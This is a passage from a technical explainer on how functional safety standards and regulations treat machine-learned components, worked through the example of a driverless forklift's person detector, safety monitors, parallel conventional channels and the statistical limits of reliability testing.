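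Ladkin proposed judging such a system by its accuracy and traceability, and by how precise its subject matter is. "Person" is a vaguer category than "pressure above 10 bar", but a detector can still identify people accurately. For an oracle, he argued, the assessor needs to know which queries the rest of the system will send and whether the oracle's answers to them are accurate. An adaptive controller has to be accurate for every input within its intended range of operation. This is a clearer target than the technology classes, although Ladkin left open how to calculate risk from it.

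### The third edition of IEC 61508

When KAN's article appeared, there were no plans to include AI in the revision of IEC 61508. But the draft third edition, which IEC circulated for voting in February 2025, added definitions of "software technology classes" to Part 4. These correspond to the classes in TR 5469.

According to IEC, the draft of Part 1 covers Class I software algorithms, and Class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope doesn't include Class III algorithms. A note adds only that the concept of safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs them.

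A buyer could easily misunderstand that note. Suppose a supplier offers the forklift's builder a computer suitable for SIL 2 with a Class III person detector already installed. The SIL 2 claim covers only the chance that the computer breaks down or calculates wrongly. If the detector doesn't recognise a crouching worker, the truck will hit him even if the computer works perfectly.

The draft would let the builder of a Class II detector claim SIL 2 under the standard itself, without having to argue that every missing method had an adequate substitute. But whether the standard covers a detector would then depend on whether it is judged to be Class II or Class III. KAN's objection to the classes therefore matters more in the new edition than it did in an advisory report.

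IEC 61508 will add little about how to develop learned software. In its summary of the changes to Part 1, IEC describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of scope, with references to external guidance. Almost all the practical content for Class II must therefore come from TS 22440.

Parts 1 and 2 are still in development, and IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote on both. The final wording may differ from the 2025 draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. That is plausible, but the page's dates aren't very reliable, since it also lists the 2025 voting draft as expected in early 2026. The 2010 edition remains current until IEC publishes the third.

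### TS 22440 has to supply the missing methods

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a series of technical specifications that builds on TR 5469. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group is writing it, with experts from the international committee on AI and the functional safety committee responsible for IEC 61508. It covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469 and applies to all kinds of AI, with specific details on machine learning. It also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

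The third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that national committees comment on, so the examples still had to go through further stages before publication.

If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440, the builder of a Class II forklift would have a standard that accepts the detector in principle but depends on requirements that are not final. The builder could work from a draft of TS 22440, as aviation developers did with early papers on multi-core processors, but would need the assessor's agreement and might have to redo some of the work.

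### Why railways are keeping their restriction

The European railway standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, is less ambiguous than IEC 61508. Its table on software architecture has an entry called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which isn't limited to fault correction. The table makes no recommendation for or against AI at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, and is more restrictive for functions with a SIL.

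iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains part of a draft amendment from April 2026. The European committee responsible for it, CENELEC TC 9X, wants to clear up misunderstandings about the entry without changing any technical requirement. It considers the existing standards for verifying AI too immature to justify less restrictive provisions. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment on the draft.

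The main clarification is that the restriction applies to the architecture of functions that run on the railway, not to the tools engineers use to write or test them. A signalling company may therefore use a language model to suggest test cases or draft source code, but the resulting software still has to meet the standard. Since an online tool may change from month to month, the draft tells companies to record the versions of models and data the tool depends on, and to consider ways of reproducing their results later, such as keeping a local copy.

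For functions that run on the railway, the draft names four challenges. The committee isn't confident that existing techniques, or any now under development, can solve them:

- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that a situation missing from them is unlikely to occur in practice.
- Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests cover and can't use static analysis to fill the gaps.
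- Engineers must confirm that the model has learned the correct function.
- Small changes to an input can mislead the model, and the model may not have learned what causes what.

The third challenge is validating how a machine-learned component handles cases that were not in its training data, which is the ability that makes machine learning useful. Suppose a driverless train uses a camera to detect people on the track. The operator wants it to recognise people who look different from everyone in the training photographs, so the validation team would have to show that it does so in situations that nobody has described.

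If a committee knows of no adequate methods for a kind of network, that network is Class III by the definitions in TR 5469. The draft of IEC 61508 leaves room for the same kind of network to be Class II. The committee and the draft differ partly in approach, because a generic standard has to cover many applications, including some with a simple environment and a low SIL, while railway signalling often needs SIL 4. There might be enough evidence for a detector that works in one warehouse at SIL 1, but not for a detector on open railway lines.

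The railway draft still explains how machine learning could fit into its process. If a learned function had to meet a SIL, the programs that contain and train the model would have to follow the ordinary requirements, and the team would need extra methods for the learned part. The railway committee therefore agrees with TR 5469 that conventional methods remain necessary but are not sufficient, though it is less confident that the additional methods exist.

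### Road vehicles have a specification for AI

Car makers already have a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which they use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, says the specification recommends following its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the risk comes from the model's behaviour. The engineers warn that the usual integrity levels may lead a company to overlook such a component.

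ISO 26262 determines the integrity level from three ratings. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure, which describes how often the situation arises, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally control the event, to C3, where it is difficult or impossible to control. If the combined risk is low enough, the result is "QM", which stands for quality management, and the component needs no ASIL. For severe injuries (S2) and normal controllability (C2), the result depends on exposure:

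| Exposure | E1, very low | E2, low | E3, medium | E4, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for S2 and C2 | QM | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |

The engineers' example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A learned perception system checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs manual steering. The engineers rated the function QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But they also rated the hazard S2 and C2, and ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for that combination, even if the function is QM. They then added a requirement for diverse ways of checking that the car is on a permitted road.

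The example shows that a QM component can still be hazardous, and a company that applied AI safety methods only to components with an ASIL could miss the hazard. It also suggests that the integrity level is a poor way to decide which learned components to examine, because the level reflects the risk from malfunctions, and a learned component can create a hazard while working as designed. But the engineers assumed that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit, so the example doesn't show how often QM components cause such problems.

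The automotive industry now has its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which gives car makers a more direct way to deal with a learned component than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives the forklift's builder. In 2018, Analog Devices noted that ISO 26262 didn't mention AI and that car makers would in theory have to fall back on IEC 61508, although AI already appeared to be widely used in new cars.

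### Aviation is moving in steps

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI applications by the role they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as part of a team, and a Level 3 system acts with much more independence. Software that lists possible airports for a diversion and leaves the choice to the pilot would be Level 1. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It introduces "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. These objectives replace conventional development assurance where it can't be applied.

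A concept paper has no legal force. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI for the first time and asked for comments. The proposal was general, and EASA planned to adapt it to particular areas of aviation later.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint working group preparing a common development process for learned components. The document is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, and it focuses on models that finish training before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

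Aviation accepted object-oriented programming and multi-core processors in similar steps. An aircraft manufacturer can already discuss a learned component with its aviation authority case by case, but no established standard yet covers the whole component as DO-178C covers ordinary software.

### What the law requires

Most of these standards are voluntary. Companies follow them because a customer, insurer or regulator expects it, or because they help to meet a legal duty. If a product complies with a standard that the European Union has "harmonised" and listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is widely used but isn't harmonised under any EU directive. A future SIL 2 claim for the forklift's detector under the third edition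 would therefore be useful evidence, but it wouldn't create this presumption.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, will apply to driverless forklifts. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in assessing a short list of products. The list includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines that contain such systems.

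It isn't clear whether this phrase covers the forklift's frozen detector, whose behaviour developed during training but no longer evolves once the truck is on sale. A builder who relies on the detector being frozen could avoid the compulsory outside assessment, but would be in serious trouble if the authorities disagreed. The builder would be sensible to ask a notified body before the design is finished.

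The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Such a machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. None of these rules sets a SIL or a maximum miss rate.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Under the original text, this category includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, if the law on those products requires an outside assessment. The developer must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July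 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The forklift's builder should check the current text before assuming that the original rules for machinery still apply.

Companies in Britain normally start from established good practice, but the IET notes that AI has no generally agreed norms for good safety practice. The forklift's builder can argue from first principles instead, but the IET recommends a precautionary approach where the possible consequences are severe and uncertain. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

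### What each document permits

| Document | What it allows for a learned component | Integrity level | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | No specific method; the developer must justify substitutes for methods that don't work | AI for fault correction: no recommendation at SIL 1, not recommended at SIL 2 to 4 | No, but customers and regulators often expect it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Class I with existing methods, Class II with additional ones, Class III only if isolated from the safety function | No SIL limit in the classification | No, advice only |
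| IEC 61508, third edition (2025 draft) | Class I, and Class II together with TS 22440 | No separate SIL limit for AI in the scope of Part 1 | Not yet published; voluntary afterwards |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Additional requirements for Class II | Depends on the final text | Needed for a Class II claim under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 |
| EN 50716 and its 2026 draft amendment | AI tools, with checks on their output; restrictions remain for functions that run on the railway | No recommendation at basic integrity, more restrictive for functions with a SIL | The standard supports approval under EU rail law; the amendment is a draft |
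| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Works alongside ASILs; Qualcomm's engineers also apply it to QM components | No |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Depends on the AI's role and the consequences of failure | No, but applicants can use it in discussions with EASA |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (SAE and EUROCAE) | Models that finish training before use | Depends on the final text | Only if an authority or a contract adopts it |
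| EU Machinery Regulation | Learned safety components, with a notified body if their behaviour is "self-evolving" | No SIL | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI that meets the Act's duties | No SIL | Yes; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

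## Can conventional safeguards contain a learned component?

A builder who doesn't want to wait for TS 22440 can leave the detector out of the safety claim. The detector and the software around it drive the forklift, and a conventional safety function stops the forklift when they make a dangerous mistake. This moves the detector from usage level A1 to level C in TR 5469.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020), functional safety standards let the builder treat a learned component as unrelated to safety if the safeguard takes on the SIL that the hazard analysis gave the component, and if the builder shows that the two are sufficiently independent. To show this, the builder must look for common-cause failures, in which one cause makes both fail, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one spreads to the other, and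 remove whatever would produce them.

### A safety monitor with a simple fallback controller

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller runs the machine and a simple one stands by. A safety monitor selects which one controls the motors. Engineers originally used this design to test new controllers on critical systems without endangering anyone.

The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. On the forklift, the complex controller finds pallets, plans routes and steers, while the simple one only brakes. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and the monitor compares it with the distance the truck needs to stop. If the margin gets too small, the monitor disconnects the complex controller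 and applies the brakes. An engineer can test this rule just above and just below its limit, as with the reactor's pressure trip.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system didn't need to know why the pilot was diving. For the same reason, such a monitor doesn't get harder to check when the controller it overrides becomes more complicated.

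*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to the forklift. A neural network drove a small rover along a corridor, and the monitor used only lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack, the rover still finished the course, with the monitor limiting its speed where it came too close to the walls.

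These individual runs show that the mechanism works, but they can't establish a failure rate. The network and the monitor also weren't fully independent. Software kept their programs apart, but they used the same lidar and ran on the same chip. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the side safety zones small to avoid many unnecessary stops. They relied partly on the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second to prevent sideways collisions. A builder who wanted to claim SIL 2 for the monitor alone couldn't count on that limit unless something outside the network enforced it.

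### What aviation requires of the monitor

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269 is the industry standard for it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern. Monitors with trusted inputs check a less trusted function, and when they detect a danger, a switch hands control to an alternative. The monitors, the switch and the alternative must all meet a higher level of assurance than the monitored function.

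Civil aviation grades this assurance from A, the strictest, to E. If the monitor and the switch need level A, current practice sets three conditions for the learned function inside them:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all its failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
- None of its failures may cause the monitor to fail.

Engineers can in principle meet the last condition by isolating the two from each other. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the other two conditions yet, partly because there is no agreed way to show what level of assurance a learned function has achieved.

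Aviation is therefore stricter than Morikawa and Matsubara, who would let the builder treat the learned component as unrelated to safety. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and can't entirely replace it. The main controller's quality matters because it affects how often the monitor has to intervene. If a monitor fails once in 100,000 interventions, it will fail on average every 10,000 hours with a poor controller that needs ten interventions an hour, and every 10 million hours with a good one that needs one intervention every 100 hours.

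### A conventional channel in parallel

Instead of putting a monitor in charge of the learned controller, the builder can let two channels work side by side. The camera and the learned detector form one channel. The other is a laser scanner with conventional logic, and either can apply the brakes. As before, the detector misses one encounter in 1,000 and the truck has ten encounters an hour. Suppose the scanner fails in one encounter in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together at a rate of

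10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This meets the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ with a factor of ten to spare, some of which the brakes will need.

But the scanner alone would fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 100 times too often. The calculation reaches SIL 2 only because it includes the assumption that the detector finds 999 people out of 1,000. The detector is therefore part of the safety claim again, and the builder needs evidence for that figure. To leave the detector out of the claim, the builder needs a scanner that misses fewer than one encounter in ten million.

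Relying on both channels may still be worthwhile, because it is much easier to show that a detector misses at most one encounter in 1,000 than at most one in ten million. Sizewell B had a second protection system, so the reliability claimed for its computer could be similarly modest.

Some standards have formal rules for splitting a requirement in this way. Under ISO 26262, a car maker can divide an ASIL B requirement between two independent channels, giving ASIL A to each, or ASIL B to one and ordinary quality management to the other. Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other way to lower the level of a learned component once the hazard analysis has set it. In aviation, a typical split gives level A to a simple monitor and level C to the complex function. Fenn and colleagues warn that if developers have already lowered the requirement for a whole system because another system backs it up,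 they can't lower it again for a part inside.

### When one cause defeats both channels

Multiplying the two failure probabilities assumes that the scanner works as well in the encounters the detector misses as in all the others. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the detector's misses also defeats the scanner. The rate becomes

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is ten times too high for SIL 2. A company with 50 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year would average one such failure a year.

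| Share of the detector's misses that also defeat the scanner | Both fail together, per hour | Below the SIL 2 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | No, exactly at the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | No |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | No |

Testing each channel separately wouldn't reveal the problem. In the 1-in-1,000 case, the scanner can still fail in only one encounter in 100,000 overall if a tenth of those failures happen in encounters that the detector also misses. The builder therefore has to test the scanner in the situations that are hardest for the detector.

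Some shared causes of failure are physical, such as dust on both lenses, a fault in a common power supply, or a bent bracket that points both sensors the wrong way. Others come from the task. The truck has to drive right up to pallets, so the builder may program the scanner to ignore objects during the last metre. If the detector is also bad at recognising people who crouch beside pallets, both sensors can miss the same person.

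Shared software can also connect the channels. Ordinary programs usually prepare a learned component's input, both in training and in operation, for example by replacing missing values. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving the monitor this same prepared input to save work. A mistake in the preparation could then mislead both channels, so the program that prepares the input would need the same level of assurance as the monitor.

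Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more learned components in parallel. ISO 26262 lets engineers disregard combinations of three or more independent hardware faults, and they suggest that simultaneous mistakes by learned components might qualify too, provided the components use different kinds of input, or different models, training data and development teams. If three detectors each miss one encounter in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same person once in a billion encounters. But if all three teams left crouching people out of their training photos, the detectors might all miss the same crouching worker. It is therefore better to pair the detector with a scanner that works on a different principle than with another network.

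### Fixed limits on speed, force and area

A limit can also reduce harm without the system having to recognise anyone. A governor on the drive motor can hold the truck to 0.3 metres per second near pallets. If the controls take half a second to react, the truck rolls 15 cm before it starts braking and about 2 cm more before it stops. Because a slow truck can still crush someone against a rack, the builder might add a bumper that limits the force by cutting the power at a light touch. A fence can keep people out of the area.

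Aviation authorities use similar limits for drones. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) notes that restricting an unmanned aircraft's altitude, speed or location can greatly affect the risk. Under the European concepts it describes, certification depends on the combination of the aircraft and its particular operation. A monitor can check in flight that the aircraft stays within the limits.

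The right speed limit depends on what the conventional sensor can reliably detect. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose that for a similar sensor on the forklift, *k* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The sensor is then certain to detect a crouching person 0.7 metres tall from 10 metres away, but a person lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, from only 2 metres.

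At 2 metres per second, the truck travels 1 metre during its half-second reaction and another metre while braking, so it stops just in time to avoid hitting the person on the floor. If the builder had to protect only people who are crouching or standing, the truck could travel at about 5.4 metres per second. Protecting people on the floor too, though they are rarer, therefore reduces the truck's safe speed by more than half.

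### NASA's neural flight controller

NASA's F-15 trials are an early example of containing a learned component. According to Ladkin, the network in such a system receives the same sensor readings as a conventional controller and modifies that controller's commands, so NASA didn't have to rely on the network for everything. A pilot was on board, and the flights took place over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert. Engineers checked the network beforehand with Monte Carlo simulation, running the system many times under randomly chosen conditions.

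The limit on area was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ladkin points out that an aircraft in trouble may come down tens of kilometres away, whereas engineers can test a driverless car on ground cleared of people. Random simulation also can't cover every condition, however many runs engineers make.

The trials show how engineers can gain experience with a learned component while exposing few people to danger. Most of the protection came from the desert and the test pilot, so the trials don't show that an airline could use such a component every day.

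Later projects have tried to build the protection into the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16 jet. This method changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. On the forklift, if the fastest safe speed were 2 metres per second, it would reduce a request for 3 to 2, and the truck could keep working.

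### Some tasks have no simple checker

The monitor on the forklift can be simple because a conventional sensor can measure the distance to an object. Near a pallet, however, the monitor would have to recognise a crouching person, which is the task that required a learned detector. The lidar method of Bansal and colleagues has the same limitation because it establishes that an obstacle exists but not what it is.

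Checking only the detector's output doesn't help much, because "no person ahead" is a valid output and looks the same whether the aisle is empty or the detector has missed someone. Fenn and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to define a safe output when the monitor has no information about the input.

They also discuss a method from 2022 that enlarges the boxes a network draws around objects. The enlargement is just big enough to guarantee that each box contains the whole object, given how inaccurate the boxes were in training. This would help if the forklift's detector cut off a worker's outstretched arm, but not if it missed the worker entirely, because there would be no box to enlarge.

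Sometimes the builder can change the task so that the truck no longer has to recognise people in order to approach a pallet. If pallets stand only in marked places and carry reflectors, conventional logic can confirm that a pallet is where it should be and stop the truck for anything else. Someone hidden behind the pallet would still be a problem.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images are often learned too

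If the detector's answer is hard to check, a monitor could instead check whether the image resembles the training photographs and stop the truck when it doesn't. The detector's own confidence score is unreliable, because networks can give wrong answers very high scores. Alternatives described by Mohseni and colleagues include training a second network to predict when the first will fail, and running the same network many times with random parts switched off to see how much the answers vary.

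One design of the latter kind needed 128 runs for each estimate. If each run takes 20 milliseconds and they run one after another, an estimate takes about 2.6 seconds. A truck moving at 2 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time. Faster hardware could reduce the delay, but the estimate would still come from the network that the monitor is supposed to check.

Fenn and colleagues list among the main difficulties with run-time assurance that many such monitors are themselves learned. If the monitor is a network, the builder has to justify a learned component at the monitor's higher level of assurance, which containment was meant to avoid. Some mistakes also occur on images that look entirely familiar, and a monitor for unfamiliar images is not designed to catch those.

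A conventional monitor can still check for conditions that engineers know are difficult. For example, a light meter can stop the truck when an aisle is too dark for the camera. This works only for causes of failure that engineers have identified and can measure.

A person could also supervise. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents an architecture adapted from TR 5469 in which the supervisor may be a human, a conventional program or another AI. The paper extends this architecture with a separate monitor that reports to a human supervisor, who also controls any updates to the model. The supervisor could notice that warnings have doubled since the warehouse changed its lighting, but couldn't stop the truck within half a second.

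### How many failures does a monitor catch?

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor applied a written rule that an object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. The tests covered 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

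The detector violated the requirement without any warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. In one of the failures it caught, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the failure because an object it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes.

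In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires knowing which objects are real pedestrians. That information is available in a simulator, so the rule can improve testing, but it can't work as a monitor on the road unless another sensor supplies the same information.

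For the forklift, catching 93.5% of misses would be a large improvement but far from enough. If the remaining 2 in 31 got through, the truck would have

10 × 1/1,000 × 2/31 ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour

This is about 650 times the SIL 2 limit. Such a rule is useful as an extra layer, but it can't justify the safety claim the way a scanner can.

### False alarms can make a safeguard unusable

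There were no false alarms in 100 runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If each run corresponds to one encounter, a forklift with that rate would stop unnecessarily almost three times in an eight-hour shift.

Bansal and colleagues show how often a cautious safeguard can stop a car unnecessarily. In their simulation, a learned driver failed to detect a stationary obstacle in its lane and crashed in all ten runs, but it never crashed when a lidar safeguard was added. When they moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it was harmless, the learned driver alone finished all ten runs. With the safeguard it finished only one, because the lidar layer couldn't determine which lane the obstacle was in and stopped the car. The researchers ended a run whenever the car stopped completely, so a car that could start again might have done better.

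When they let the safeguard use the learned driver's lane markings, it finished seven of the ten runs. They prove that this doesn't weaken the protection against missed obstacles as long as the lane markings are correct and neither function uses the other's output. But both functions use the same sensor data, so glare might disrupt both at once. The proof doesn't cover that case, and the researchers accept that the risk is then higher than if the safeguard had ignored the lanes.

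The forklift's builder could go further and have the scanner ignore any object that the detector classifies as a pallet. This would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the protection, because the scanner would ignore a crouching worker whom the detector mistook for part of a pallet.

Frequent false alarms also give people a reason to switch a safeguard off. In 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin reports that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system in favour of its own, which didn't brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Whatever Uber's reason, the car no longer had the independent second channel that Volvo had given it.

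### Stopping isn't always safe

The monitor has to apply the brakes while the truck can still stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can keep from crashing. If the forklift decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it may travel at no more than 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from an obstacle, and somewhat less to allow for its reaction time.

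People make this harder because they move. A worker who steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead can make a collision unavoidable, so the truck has to slow down near racks before anyone appears. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still, although their guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away.

Other machines can't stop at all, so an aeroplane's fallback might be to circle in a safe area, and a spacecraft's to move to a safe orbit. Even on the forklift, hard braking could throw a raised load onto someone, so the fallback may need to brake gently when the forks are up, and so start earlier.

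A system with several fallbacks needs a way to choose between them. Fenn and colleagues warn that this choice can involve so much uncertainty that it needs its own complex function, possibly a learned one, which is then at least as hard to justify as the component it was meant to contain. The builder can avoid the choice by lowering the forks before every journey and keeping the truck slow enough to brake gently in any aisle, but the truck then moves fewer pallets per shift.

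## Can testing and operating experience replace a design that can be understood?

If a laser scanner and the learned detector can both brake the forklift, the builder needs evidence that the detector misses no more than one person in 1,000. Nobody has to understand the detector to get that evidence. If it really missed one in 1,000, the chance that it would find 3,000 people in a row is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

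A run of 3,000 encounters without a miss therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. At ten encounters an hour, one truck needs 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running. Without the scanner, the detector has to miss fewer than one person in ten million, and testing that claim the same way would be too expensive for most companies.

### How long must the truck run without a failure?

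Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that none happens in *t* hours is e^(−λt). If λ is the highest rate the builder may accept, a truck that is no better than this has at most that chance of a clean record. To claim a lower rate with confidence *C*, the builder runs the test until the chance has fallen to 1 − *C*:

*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ λ

To show with 95% confidence that they meet the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the trucks need to run for about 3 million hours without one (−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁶). A hundred trucks would take 3.4 years running day and night, or 15 years on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year.

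| SIL | Failure-free hours, high demand | Time for 100 trucks running continuously | Failure-free demands, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 4 months | 30 |
| 2 | 3 million | 3.4 years | 300 |
| 3 | 30 million | 34 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 300 million | 342 years | 30,000 |

The last column shows why testing can do much more for the reactor's pressure trip. A technician who simulates one pressure rise a minute can produce 300 demands in five hours, provided the demands vary as real ones would.

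A single failure makes the test longer. The test must then run until a detector failing at the limit rate would have only a 5% chance of showing one failure or none, which takes 4.74 million hours, or 5.4 years for the hundred trucks. Two failures raise the requirement to 6.3 million hours, and three to 7.8 million. These figures apply only if the engineers don't change the detector. If they retrain it to correct the miss, they have a new version and need a separate argument for counting the old hours.

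A good detector can also fail the test. Even if its true rate of dangerous failures is a tenth of the limit, it has a 26% chance of at least one in 3 million hours. Its rate would have to be 58 times lower than the limit for it to have a 95% chance of having none. Bad detectors are much easier to catch. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would do so about 30,000 times during the same test.

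### The test has to resemble the work

The formula works only if the test has the same operational profile as the later use, meaning the same mix of situations with the same frequencies. Suppose the detector misses one crouching person in 1,000 and never misses anyone else. In the test warehouse, one encounter in 100,000 involves somebody crouching. At ten encounters an hour, the truck has

10 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

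and is well inside SIL 2. In another warehouse, which stores small goods on the bottom shelves, one encounter in 1,000 involves somebody crouching. The rate there is 10⁻⁵, ten times too high, although nobody has changed the detector.

A computer can replay a day's recorded driving in minutes, but replaying the same recording again adds no evidence, because a frozen detector gives the same answer to the same images. A builder who replays 30,000 recorded encounters a thousand times still has evidence from only 30,000 encounters. A simulator can produce new scenes, but the builder must then show that simulated people are as hard to detect as real ones.

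Somebody also has to notice the failures. If the detector misses a worker who then happens to step aside, there is no accident and perhaps no record. The scanner could log the people it saw and the detector missed, but it could not log the people both missed, and those misses are the most important.

### Why extreme reliability is out of reach

The strictest requirements are far beyond any realistic test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted their classic paper on the subject. In that paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The observer should give it a chance of

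*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

They then looked for other evidence that might close the gap. Finding and removing faults improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

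A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a development method has met its target on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, its chance of succeeding on the next one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. Even that is likely to be too high, because it assumes the new project is the same kind of task as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

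They didn't deny that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by running very many switches, and an assessor has to decide before a system has been used that much.

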